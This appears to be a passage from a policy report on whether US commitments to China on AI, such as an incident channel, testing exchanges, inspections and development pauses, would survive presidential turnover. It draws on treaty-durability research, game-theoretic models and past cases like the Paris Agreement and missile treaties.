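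Garcia's inferences are less secure than his comparison of the texts. The report says relations have entered a "strategic stalemate", a phrase from Mao Zedong's 1938 lectures on how a weaker power can win a long war. In Mao's account, the weaker side uses the stalemate to build strength for a counteroffensive. Garcia says the term has only one meaning for Chinese policy readers. Wang and Jiang also use the term and cite the lectures, but note that some Chinese scholars reject it, partly because it suggests a later counteroffensive. They reply that scholars need not be bound by its original meaning.

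Garcia also notes that the Foreign Ministry has not repeated the phrase, and he takes this as a sign that the phrase reflects internal thinking. He may be right, since the ministry has diplomatic reasons to avoid it. But if CICIR's use of the phrase and the ministry's avoidance of it both count as evidence of the same hidden belief, that belief is very hard to disprove.

Expert opinion in China can also change faster than American institutions. According to Sinification's *Strategic Stability, Structural Strain* (2026), the optimism that followed the May summit had cooled by the end of the month, and analysts had become more cautious about Trump's remarks on Taiwan, partly because of the wider institutional setting in Washington. The slogans have changed too. Tracking People's Daily observed that the Biden administration wanted "guardrails" on competition in 2022 and 2023, while in 2026 Chinese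 officials and scholars talk about managing its boundaries.

Optimistic statements deserve as much caution as complaints. *US-China summit outcomes; Constructive relationship of strategic stability* (Bishop, 2026) quotes the commentator Li Haokai, who said that very few serious strategists in China viewed the May summit as positively as it appeared. Li based this on assessments by several prominent scholars, including Wu Xinbo, yet Wu praised the September summit on state radio.

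Better evidence would come from choices in which China had to give something up. Suppose Washington offered Beijing either a large concession in an executive order or a smaller one in a statute. If China chose the statute, it would be accepting less in return for durability, and the difference between the two concessions would show roughly how much it doubted that the next president would keep the order. There is no public record of such an offer on AI.

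Records of private talks would also help, especially if the same people took part before and after an American election. Tsinghua's security centre and the Brookings Institution have held fourteen rounds of unofficial talks on AI since October 2019, spanning two changes of president. Notes from these talks could show whether Chinese participants became less willing to discuss burdensome measures as an election approached, and whether they gave the election as a reason. The two institutions have published a joint progress report and lists of AI terms, but these don't show either.

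Researchers could also run an anonymous experiment with Chinese foreign policy experts. They would show everybody the same draft AI agreement, but tell half that Congress had approved it and the other half that only the president had. If doubts about American elections affect what China would accept, the first group should be willing to give up more. These experts would not be the people who decide, though. The best evidence of what the decision-makers think is probably in the papers that institutes such as CICIR write for the leadership, and China is unlikely to release them for decades.

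## How often American commitments end when the presidency changes hands

Most American agreements with other governments outlast the president who made them, largely because few people in Washington think about them. Between 1977 and 1996, presidents negotiated nearly 4,000 executive agreements and about 300 treaties, according to The Monkey Cage's *If the Iran deal had been a Senate-confirmed treaty* (2018). That is more than 200 a year, many on matters such as postal rates, double taxation and fishing. A president who wanted to undo a predecessor's work would not bother with most of them.

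No study seems to have measured what share of all American commitments end when the presidency changes hands. Researchers have come close by measuring how long agreements last in different legal forms, whether new leaders break old alliances, and how often countries withdraw from treaties. Da Wei and others who fear that each American party undoes the other's work are thinking of the agreements voters have heard of, which are a much smaller set.

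### Whether the Senate's approval makes an agreement last

Julian Nyarko, a legal scholar, made the main statistical comparison of treaties and executive agreements in a 2019 article for the *American Journal of International Law*. He used *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list of agreements that bind the United States, to follow agreements the country made between 1982 and 2012. He counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list. He applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live after different treatments. Its basic quantity is the hazard, the chance that an agreement still in force at the start of a year will end during that year.

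Treaties still in force were less likely to end at any given time than executive agreements. The gap remained after Nyarko controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and how far Democrats and Republicans shared control of the government.

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, thinks Nyarko measured the wrong thing. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) points out that many agreements leave the list because the governments meant them to be short. The United States and Taiwan made four successive agreements on surplus American farm goods between 1957 and 1967, changing the products and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count deals like these as repeated failures, although the two governments were cooperating throughout.

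Koremenos tested the point on her own random sample of 234 international agreements, 76 of which included the United States. The American executive agreements in it were far more likely than the treaties to have a fixed end date and to deal with subjects where shocks could change who gained from cooperation. However, she did not rerun Nyarko's analysis to account for how long each agreement was meant to last, so some of the advantage he found for treaties may be real.

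She adds that a treaty can last for ever because it requires so little. For example, the United States ratified the convention against racial discrimination with no end date, but she thinks it probably changed American behaviour less than a series of short agreements on coffee quotas did.

A further difficulty is that governments choose the legal form of their agreements. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, asks why presidents bother with Senate treaties when an easier substitute exists, and compares the treaties to a $2,000 kitchen knife from a company that also sells a similar one for $100. People who buy the expensive knife probably intended to look after it anyway. Presidents may likewise send the Senate mainly agreements they already expect both parties to keep.

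An example with invented numbers shows how much this could distort the comparison. Suppose that, whatever their legal form, uncontroversial agreements have a 2 per cent chance of ending each year and controversial ones a 10 per cent chance. If nine in ten treaties are uncontroversial but only half of executive agreements are, 2.8 per cent of treaties and 6 per cent of executive agreements will end each year. Treaties would look more than twice as durable even though legal form had no effect. Nyarko controls for subject and partner, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because the opposition can dislike one defence agreement much more than another with the same ally.

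A Chinese negotiator might not care whether Senate approval makes an agreement last or only reveals support that already existed. Either way, if 67 senators approve an agreement, including some from the party that does not hold the White House, the vote is good evidence that the next president will keep it. But if the vote only reveals existing support, a president cannot make a divisive AI agreement last by calling it a treaty, because the senators who would want the next president to cancel it would vote against it now.

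American treaties with the Soviet Union are a closer comparison for AI commitments than most of the agreements in these samples, because they limited what a rival could build. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned a whole class of weapons. Both had the Senate's consent and lasted about thirty years. Each survived three changes of party in the White House and ended under the president who took office at the fourth. Partisan revenge is a poor explanation, because both treaties were signed and abandoned by Republican presidents. George W. Bush wanted missile defences that the first treaty forbade. Donald Trump accused Russia of cheating on the second, and his officials also complained that China remained free to build the missiles it banned.

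### What new leaders do with old promises

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether elections make democracies unreliable. Kurt Gaubatz found in 1996 that military alliances between two democracies lasted longer than other alliances. He suggested that democracies have fairly stable public preferences, orderly successions and laws that constrain leaders. But he found no similar advantage for alliances between a democracy and a non-democracy, so his findings offer Beijing little reassurance.

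Lisa Martin argues in her 2000 book *Democratic Commitments* that when lawmakers take part from the start, a foreign government learns early what they will not accept, and the promises that emerge are more credible because lawmakers have agreed to carry them out. None of the AI arrangements of 2026 has this advantage, since Congress did not vote on any of them.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested the effect of turnover more directly. They examined whether countries broke their military alliances when a new leader relied on different domestic groups from the previous one, as when a party of business replaces a party of labour. Such changes made non-democracies more likely to break an alliance, but the researchers found no comparable effect in democracies.

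In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) extended earlier joint work to all countries with more than half a million people between 1919 and 2018. They examined alliances, votes at the United Nations, sanctions and trade. New leaders with new supporters tended to change foreign policy, but in the first three areas democracies were at least as steady as other countries and often steadier. They suggest two reasons for this. Successive presidents of a democracy each need about half the voters, so many of the same people support both. A president who wants to change course may also meet resistance from Congress, the courts or officials.

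Trade was the exception, because democracies changed as readily as other states did. This is a concern for the AI dialogue, which the two governments have attached to their trade talks. The exception is uncertain, however, because an earlier study, *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith, 2004), found that democratic institutions did soften a new leader's effect on trade. The two studies may differ because the later one singled out leaders with new supporters.

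Mattes (2023) said in a *Book Talk* interview that the United States was also unusually steady in its use of sanctions. Chinese commentators who expect both parties to keep restricting China could cite that finding. American presidents may be less consistent in rewarding a rival than in punishing one.

In the same interview, a year before the 2024 election, Mattes predicted that American policy on China would show a good deal of continuity whoever won. She was roughly right about the chip controls for the first year or so. But she also warned that polarisation could end the pattern she and Leeds had found, because if hardly any voters are left in the middle, successive presidents no longer share supporters. Most of their hundred years of data come from times when politics was calmer than it is today. The findings on alliances also concern promises to allies, and the United States has no alliance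 with China.

### How often countries walk out

News coverage makes withdrawal look more common than it is. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year worldwide, with no upward trend. By some calculations, governments fail to carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to leave. In 2018 Trump announced that the United States would quit the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail, but the country stayed after winning better rates, particularly relative to China.

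About half of the countries that leave an organisation eventually return. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice, under Reagan and under Trump, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Biden's administration rejoined in 2023, partly to keep China from gaining influence in America's absence. Rivalry with China can bring Washington back to an institution as well as drive it out. But a return can take a long time. After Reagan's exit, the United States stayed out until 2003, even though Bill Clinton, a Democrat, was president for eight of those years.

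In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that only a handful of these were among the roughly 90 formal organisations to which the United States belongs. Many of the rest were forums, funds or programmes, and a few did not have countries as members at all. This makes the order look less sweeping, although it did include the UN climate convention.

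*Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a University of Washington dissertation, gives a far higher number: more than 4,800 withdrawals from treaties between 1919 and 2019. The two counts are compatible because the dissertation covers all kinds of treaties, many of which create no organisation. Some of the countries that left most often, such as Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands, are also among the keenest to cooperate. In many cases they were probably replacing old treaties with newer ones, not breaking faith. Countries left security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. An AI agreement could fall into either group, depending on whether Washington came to see it mainly as a way to prevent disaster or to regulate companies.

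Presidents before Trump also undid their predecessors' agreements. In late 2016 John Brennan, then director of the CIA, said it would be almost unprecedented for one administration to tear up another's agreement. Ballotpedia's *Would it be almost unprecedented for Donald Trump to terminate the Iran nuclear deal?* corrected him. It found at least five presidents who had ended executive agreements and cited a legal study that counted nine who had left treaties.

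Governments seem to become more cautious about making treaties with a country that has left one they share. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) compared how often governments ratified multilateral treaties with a country before and after it withdrew from one. The remaining members later ratified 7 to 8 per cent fewer treaties with that country, and the drop was larger when the withdrawal attracted more public attention. Countries outside the abandoned treaty did not react. China was a party to both the Paris and Iran agreements, so Schmidt's findings suggest it would be modestly more cautious.

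### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden was about to leave office when the United States and China reached their first understanding on military AI. He met Xi in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election and 65 days before Trump took office. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reports that the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to ..." and stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

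Jake Sullivan told reporters the same day that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The official Chinese summary of the meeting also included the point about nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report in *Dawn*. Both governments put the commitment in writing for their own publics, but they have not done so with the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit.

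The statement is narrower than some later descriptions of it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says that the two leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems. The White House text does not include that promise. It covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and leaves both militaries free to use AI to detect an incoming attack, pick targets or advise the person who decides. It also doesn't define human control, so having an officer approve a machine's recommendation within four minutes might count.

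The United States gave up nothing by agreeing. The Pentagon had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to make similar statements. China shifted its position in Lima, but only in words. Xi offered them knowing that Biden had two months left in office, and told him that China was ready to work with the new administration, according to a DW report citing the Chinese state news agency.

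Trump's administration seems to have neither endorsed nor renounced the statement since then. The passages on AI that the two governments published in September 2026 do not repeat it. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House that month, Xi urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs on the technology. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons or the Lima meeting in Reuters' account of his interview about Shenzhen.

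In substance, though, Trump appears to have accepted Biden's principle and widened it. Firing a nuclear weapon is a major military operation, so a government that kept the Shenzhen understanding as Bessent described it would also keep the Lima statement. Bessent said the race for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding, AsiaOne reported. But as of 28 November, neither government had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

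Congress has partly protected the American position on AI and nuclear weapons from a change of president. Under the annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024, it is American policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A new president cannot revoke this provision alone, but it is a statement of policy and not a promise to China.

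The Lima statement is a doubtful example of a commitment that survived turnover. Neither government has a practical way to check whether the other is keeping it, and Trump could have privately decided to ignore it without any visible change.

### Other arrangements that passed between presidents

| Arrangement | Started or reopened under | Changes of party while it ran | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
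| Science and technology agreement | Carter, 1979 | Seven | Extended to August 2029, without AI |
| Fulbright academic exchanges with China | Carter, 1979 | Five | Trump ended them by executive order in July 2020 |
| Military maritime agreement | Clinton, 1998 | Five | Meetings continue, after long gaps |
| Cabinet-level economic dialogue | George W. Bush, 2006 | Four | Each new president changed its name or format |

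Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the science and technology agreement in Washington on 31 January 1979, within weeks of establishing diplomatic relations. The agreement, which Carter made as an executive agreement, allows the two countries' government agencies to run joint research. Successive administrations renewed it, usually for five years at a time. Trump's officials renewed it in 2018, the year he started a trade war with China, after negotiating changes to its intellectual property terms.

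The agreement came closest to ending in the middle of a presidency. It was due to expire in August 2023, and Republicans in Congress wanted Biden to let it end because they believed joint research had helped the Chinese military. His administration extended it twice, for six months each time, then let it lapse in August 2024. The two governments signed a five-year extension on 13 December, backdated to August. Trump took office 38 days later and does not appear to have ended it.

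To renew the agreement, the two governments had to narrow it. It now covers only basic research, has stronger terms on sharing data and protecting researchers, and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. Their longest-running piece of scientific cooperation therefore survived partly because they removed the subject on which they now compete hardest. A count of surviving agreements would include this one but would not show how much it had narrowed.

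Its history supports Koremenos's argument that a series of short agreements can sustain cooperation for decades. It also shows the weakness of an end date, which gives opponents a regular chance to kill an agreement even when the president has not changed. The next president will have to decide whether to renew, because the current term expires on 27 August 2029, seven months after that president takes office.

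The military maritime agreement of January 1998 commits the American and Chinese defence ministries to regular meetings about safety at sea and in the air. It has no rules on how close ships or aircraft may come to each other. Its first serious test came on 1 April 2001, ten weeks into George W. Bush's presidency, when a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for eleven days. The agreement neither prevented the collision nor did much to settle the crisis, but American and Chinese officers held a special meeting under it that September to discuss how to avoid another collision.

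China has caused the best-known interruptions to these maritime meetings. In December 2020 its officers did not appear for a video session, and China said the two sides had not settled the agenda. In August 2022 it cancelled the talks along with other military contacts, and the talks did not resume until April 2024. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that military communication should continue through the coming transition. It did continue, and the two sides held a session in Shanghai in April 2025, less than three months after Trump returned to office.

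Neither agreement kept Congress or the president from restricting China in other ways or required much of American companies. The Fulbright exchanges did not require much either, yet Trump ended them in an order punishing Beijing for its treatment of Hong Kong, and Biden did not restore them. An arrangement that requires little can still be convenient to cancel when a president wants to show anger.

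The cabinet-level economic talks with China are the nearest precedent for the AI dialogue. Every president since Bush has held such talks, but none has kept his predecessor's arrangements for them. Bush started a Strategic Economic Dialogue in 2006, and Obama merged it with security talks in 2009. Trump replaced that in 2017 with a Comprehensive Economic Dialogue, which met once. Biden's officials set up economic and financial working groups in 2023, and since 2025 Bessent and He Lifeng have met for trade consultations.

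### Where the AI pledges fall

These cases suggest that the incident channel has a good chance of still formally existing in 2030. It is inexpensive, it concerns accidents, and a president who closed it would have to explain why. It is more likely that one side will stop answering during a dispute, as happened with the maritime agreement and the military telephone link. The AI dialogue is less likely to last. A new president will probably want some talks with China on AI, but may let the current ones lapse and take a year or two to start others under a name that does not come from Trump.

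The understanding on military decisions will probably last in the same sense as the nuclear statement, because no outsider can tell whether either government has stopped keeping it.

Statistics on ordinary agreements are a much weaker guide to the survival of a pledge to limit what American laboratories may train. A new president might inherit 290 obscure agreements, each with a 99 per cent chance of surviving the term, and ten controversial ones, each with an even chance. About 97 per cent of the 300 would survive. That figure would be accurate but close to useless to a Chinese negotiator discussing one of the ten.

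The US withdrawals from the Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal are a fair warning about agreements that one party opposed from the start and Congress never approved. But someone who knew only those two cases would overestimate the chance that the next president will close the incident channel, which neither party has campaigned against.

A limit on AI training would resemble the commitments that ended when the presidency changed hands if a president made it alone over the other party's objections. With the Senate's consent, it would be more like the missile treaties, which lasted three decades. But the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended when an American president wanted weapons it prohibited, and a future president could want a prohibited AI system much sooner than thirty years after signing.

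## How an expected early end changes what China will put into an agreement

A Chinese official who doubts that an American pledge will survive the next inauguration may still have good reason to sign an agreement. The doubt matters much more if China must give up money, secrets or time at the start and cannot get them back than if it contributes year by year and can stop at any time.

### Cooperation that each side can stop

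Suppose the two governments promise to tell each other every year about dangerous behaviour they find in advanced AI models. Each would like to receive the other's reports while keeping its own secret. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and give each outcome a score. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses a common set of values:

- T = 5, the temptation, for a government that withholds its report while the other sends one
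- R = 3, the reward, for each when both report
- P = 1, the punishment, for each when neither does
- S = 0, the sucker's payoff, for a government that reports while the other withholds

If they play only once, withholding pays better whatever the other does, so both withhold and get 1 when they could have had 3.

Repetition can solve this. Suppose each government reports until the other fails to, and then never reports again. A government that withholds this year gains T − R, or 2, at once, but loses R − P, also 2, in every later year of the agreement. How much those later years matter depends on two numbers. The discount factor, δ, is what a benefit a year from now is worth today. The survival probability, s, is the chance that an agreement in force this year will still be in force next year. Both governments have reason to keep reporting if

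δ × s ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these scores, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.95, s must be at least 0.53. The parties could therefore still comply with an agreement while it lasted, even if it had nearly an even chance of collapsing every year.

Most of the risk from American turnover falls at inaugurations rather than evenly across the years. If the agreement is safe during each four-year term and survives each inauguration with probability q, cheating is most tempting in a president's last year. With the same scores, both governments would still report in that year if q were at least 0.23.

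With a bigger temptation, the yearly survival probability would have to be considerably higher, at least 0.90 if T were 15. Limits on AI development may be closer to this case, because a government that secretly broke them might gain a large lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that a key question in comparing AI agreements is how much the first country to defect improves its chance of winning the race.

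### When both sides know the end date

Cooperation can unravel if both governments are certain that the next president will cancel the agreement on 20 January 2029. In the last round before that date, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both withhold their reports. Both can foresee this, so neither gains by reporting in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first, so an agreement that could have worked for two years fails immediately.

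In experiments by Embrey and colleagues, which *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* cites, players who knew when the game would end still often cooperated early on and stopped towards the end. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon (1998) gives little weight to unraveling because it depends on both players knowing exactly which round is the last. Neither government knows that about an AI agreement, since the next president might keep it. Officials are therefore more likely to become less forthcoming during 2028 than to give up in 2027.

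Trump's inability to run again may also matter. Sahuguet and Conconi's *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* models two countries whose leaders serve limited terms, and finds that full cooperation lasts only if those leaders can be re-elected. Their later paper, *Policymakers' Horizon and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, shows that the prospect of re-election can even make cooperation easier than it would be between leaders who stay in office forever. By this reasoning, a president in his final term is a poor partner, though Trump could still care about his legacy or his party's next candidate.

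### When China pays at the start

In the repeated game, a government can stop contributing whenever it likes. But many of the most burdensome AI measures would require China to give something up before it knew who the next US president would be.

An example with invented numbers shows how an expected early end changes China's decision. China gives up 40 at signing and cannot recover any of it. The agreement brings China 10 a year, starting immediately, and each year's delay reduces the value of a benefit by 5 per cent. Trump keeps the agreement until he leaves, and his successor keeps it with probability q. The calculation ends with the successor's term.

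If the two governments sign in January 2027, two years before the next inauguration, China can count on benefits of 10 + 9.5 = 19.5 while Trump is in office. The following four years are worth 33.5 today if the new president keeps the agreement. If the probability of that is q, China's expected benefit is 19.5 + 33.5q. This equals or exceeds the 40 that China gives up only if q is at least about 0.61.

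If they sign on inauguration day instead, China can count on a full four-year term, worth 37.1. The following term adds 30.2q, so a q of only 0.10 is enough. The table shows the most China could put in at signing without expecting a loss.

| Chance that the next president keeps the agreement | Signed two years before an inauguration | Signed at an inauguration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5 | 37.1 |
| 0.25 | 27.9 | 44.7 |
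| 0.5 | 36.2 | 52.2 |
| 0.75 | 44.6 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 53.0 | 67.3 |

The second column has an advantage because it covers eight years and the first covers only six. Counting six years in both would raise the lower threshold from 0.10 to 0.18, still far below 0.61.

If China puts 2 into a hotline and gets the same 10 a year from it, China comes out ahead in the first year, even if the next president is certain to close the hotline. Shen Weizhong's argument that two more good years are worth having rests on this arithmetic.

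The problem is the part of the cost that China cannot recover. If it could recover 20 of its 40 when a new president cancelled the 2027 agreement, it would need a q of only 0.16.

Chinese exporters once faced a choice of this kind. From 1980 the United States gave Chinese goods its ordinary low tariffs, but only temporarily, and in the 1990s Congress voted every year on whether to end them. The House passed a bill to do so three times, but Congress never ended them. If it had done so in 2000, the average tariff would have risen from 4 to 31 per cent. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) found that this threat discouraged Chinese firms from investing in exports to America. It estimates that removing the threat, when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, explains over a third of the growth in those exports between 2000 and 2005. The effect appeared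 only in industries where exporting involved sunk costs.

Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, agree that the doubt held back trade but think most of the effect came earlier. They used trade figures to estimate how likely exporters thought a reversal was. The estimate fell from above 70 per cent in the early 1980s to about 10 per cent by the mid-1990s and about 5 per cent by 2001. They think much of the boom after 2001 was a delayed response to the 1980 tariff cut and to the growing confidence that followed.

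These studies concern companies seeking profit, while Xi might accept a bad bargain for prestige or a calmer relationship. But they show Chinese decision-makers withholding money because American policy might change, which is firmer evidence for the mechanism than a scholar's complaint about American elections.

### What this means for AI measures

The five measures below run roughly from the least sunk cost to the most. The order is a judgement, since there are no reliable estimates of what each would cost China.

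| Measure | What China would give up | What it could recover if the agreement ended |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Staff time, equipment, the work of agreeing procedures | Most of it, since the staff could do other work |
| Exchange of testing methods | Experts' time and some knowledge of how China finds faults in models | The experts' time from then on, but not the methods already shared |
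| Disclosure of sensitive information | Secrets about models, chips or training | None of the secrets already disclosed |
| Inspections | Monitoring costs and the secrecy of the sites | Control of access, but not what inspectors had seen |
| Limits on development | Months of progress, and any chips it dismantled | The use of idle chips, but not the lost months |

The possibility that the incident channel will end after the administration changes in January 2029 is a weak reason for China to hold back on it, because China would lose little of what it had put in. China would lose more if its warnings revealed an exploitable weakness, but that risk depends on what the warnings say and would exist even if the channel were permanent.

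Exchanging testing methods is also fairly safe, because China would keep whatever it learned from the Americans. It could begin with methods its laboratories have already published. The risk grows when a test reveals how to make a model do something dangerous or requires access to the model's inner workings.

Sensitive information loses value at different speeds. A training technique that Chinese engineers disclosed in 2027 might be obsolete by 2029, while the layout of a secure data centre could stay useful to an American planner for a decade. China would therefore need more confidence in the next president to disclose the layout than to disclose the technique.

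Inspections raise a problem that a longer agreement would not solve. Soviet leaders rejected them in the 1950s because they did not believe American assurances that inspectors would not spy. Fearon recounts that Nikita Khrushchev likened an inspector to a mouse in a room with cheese, telling the American diplomat Averell Harriman, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." An inspector who spied could do the damage on the first visit, four years before any change of president. Cai Cuihong's objection to "intrusive audits" is closer to Khrushchev's worry than to fear of the next election. A longer agreement would still give China more years of benefit in return for the exposure.

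Limits on development would be the hardest commitment for China to justify if it expected an agreement to end early. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in development between a leading country and one six months behind. Both must pay for monitoring before the pause starts, and neither gets the money back if it catches the other cheating. In the main example, cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, before monitoring costs, and enough monitoring to deter cheating costs 0.86. A country that expected the pause to end early would expect to gain less than 1.5, so it would be willing to pay for less monitoring.

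The pause also becomes harder to sustain with time, even if no president cancels it. Both countries keep adding computing power, so the time a cheating follower would need to catch the leader falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. Monitoring then costs 1.80, more than the pause is worth. In this example, voluntary cooperation lasts 18.9 months, so a pause that began in January 2027 would fail in August 2028, five months before Trump leaves office.

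That date depends on illustrative figures, and Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control. Halving the monitoring cost extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. The model also leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors in, which may matter more to Chinese officials than the money. Still, the model suggests that a Chinese negotiator considering a pause should worry about falling behind undetected at least as much as about the next inauguration.

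A longer plan has both problems. Plan A, a proposal from the American forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. The agreement would have to survive at least two inaugurations. If it had a four-in-five chance of surviving each one, it would have only a 64 per cent chance of surviving two.

### Why a short life can make signing easier

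Fearon argues that a long-lasting agreement is easier to enforce but can be harder to reach. There are usually several agreements that two governments would both prefer to having none, and each holds out for the one it likes best. If the agreement will last for decades, getting better terms is worth a great deal, and a patient government loses little by waiting another month.

His model has two stages. In the first, both governments hold out, worse off without an agreement, until one gives in. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the terms they chose. In one of his examples, leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest case, they take a year on average to agree and have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within that time. The risk that an agreement will lapse works like extra discounting. If it raised the discount rate to 30 per cent, his formula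 would give an average wait of four months.

The two governments might settle an AI agreement sooner if neither expected its terms to bind them for long. China could accept an awkward definition of "AI incident" in 2027 if it expected to renegotiate it in 2029. If the agreement were permanent, the same wording would be worth months of argument.

History offers some support. Fearon describes how American and Soviet negotiators argued at length over which weapons to count in the talks that produced the 1972 missile agreements. By then, satellites had made enforcement less of an obstacle. Deadlines can also help, but not reliably. In the world trade talks that ended in 1967, negotiators made the key concessions just before the American side's authority from Congress expired. Two rounds later, they let such deadlines pass three times.

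Governments may also expect an agreement to end too soon to be worth bargaining over. Fearon predicts that if neither government expects the other to keep its promises, they will discuss how to make enforcement possible, sign something vague for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. The September texts do not define an incident, which fits the prediction of a vague agreement. But a telephone line may not need a more precise text, so the vagueness is only weak evidence that either government thought a stronger agreement could not be enforced.

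He is also less certain that long agreements cause delay when governments can divide the benefits in many ways, as they usually can. In those cases, some bargaining models predict long delays and others predict an immediate deal.

Faster bargaining doesn't make China willing to put more into an agreement. In the investment example, it would still need a q of 0.61 to justify putting in 40 in January 2027. But bargaining time matters a good deal after an inauguration, when a new agreement has a full presidential term ahead of it and both governments have more reason to hold out for a better deal. If talks began in January 2029 and took two years, they would end with two years left before the next inauguration, and China would again need a q of 0.61.

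### What the simple model leaves out

The investment example assumes that Trump keeps the agreement until he leaves office, which is generous to him. If each president had a 10 per cent chance of ending it in any year, China would need a q of 0.91 instead of 0.61. Someone who thinks Washington's next restriction matters more than its next election would find 0.91 more realistic.

It is also pessimistic about the distant future. If the next president's approval made the agreement permanent, a q of just 0.11 would be enough. Few people would expect an agreement on today's AI to stay useful for ever, but the threshold clearly depends on how far ahead Chinese officials look. The record of past American agreements also does not give a single value for q.

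An agreement's chance of survival probably depends on its contents. The fate of Biden's order on AI suggests that promises restraining American companies are the most at risk after an election. If so, the measures for which China needs the highest chance of survival may have the lowest.

The benefits are also unlikely to arrive at a steady 10 a year. A limit that prevented one disaster in 2027 could by 2028 have been worth everything China gave up for it, while a monitoring system might produce nothing useful for three years. In Eichner and Kollenbach's (2023) model of environmental agreements, countries nearing the end of an agreement invest too little in clean technology that takes a long time to produce benefits, but not in technology that produces them quickly. China might likewise staff a hotline in 2028 but postpone building secure inspection equipment.

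China could also end up worse off than it expected when the agreement comes up for renewal, even if the next administration wants to keep it. Once China has paid for equipment or disclosed secrets, it cannot undo either, so the new administration can demand better terms. Economists call this a hold-up problem. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) finds that it can recur every time countries negotiate if the agreement does not specify their investments.

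China can also wait. Handley and Limão explain that the chance to invest later, once the danger of reversal is clearer, is a reason not to invest now. Beijing could keep talking without committing to much until January 2029, then consider larger commitments once it knows who the new president is. That would be sensible if an agreement would be just as useful two years later, but with AI it might not be, and China would go without whatever protection the agreement could have provided in the meantime.

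American political instability may even encourage a president to sign an agreement. Harstad and Kessler, in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, show that politicians can use environmental treaties to commit future governments to policies they would otherwise be tempted to abandon. In their model, more countries sign when politics is unstable and polarised. But a treaty can bind future governments only if it is hard to leave, and none of the AI commitments of 2026 is hard to leave.

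## What China did after earlier American reversals

If Chinese officials act on their doubts about American promises, we would expect China to have put less into shared projects after Washington withdrew from them, especially where it could not get its money back. Climate policy, AI chips and the Iran nuclear agreement are three cases where this can be checked. China sometimes held back, but it nearly always had another reason to.

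### Climate policy after two American exits

Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and China carried on. Xi received Jerry Brown, the governor of California, in Beijing five days later. By the end of the year China had joined Canada and the European Union in starting regular meetings of climate ministers, and had announced a national carbon market. Chinese companies installed 53 gigawatts of solar power in 2017, a world record at the time. (A large nuclear reactor has a capacity of about one gigawatt, though it runs for far more of the year than a solar panel.)

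China's solar installations fell to about 30 gigawatts in 2019. The government had abruptly cut solar subsidies in May 2018 because they had become too expensive, and that is a more likely cause of the fall than a delayed reaction to the American exit.

Each member of the Paris Agreement submits a national pledge and updates it every five years. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) compares China's three so far:

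| | Pledge of 2016 | Pledge of 2021 | Pledge of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American position | Joining | Back in | Leaving again |
| Emissions | Carbon dioxide to peak around 2030 | Peak before 2030, carbon neutrality before 2060 | All greenhouse gases 7–10% below their peak by 2035 |
| Energy from non-fossil sources | About 20% by 2030 | About 25% by 2030 | 30% by 2035 |
| Wind and solar capacity | No target | Over 1,200 gigawatts by 2030 | 3,600 gigawatts by 2035 |

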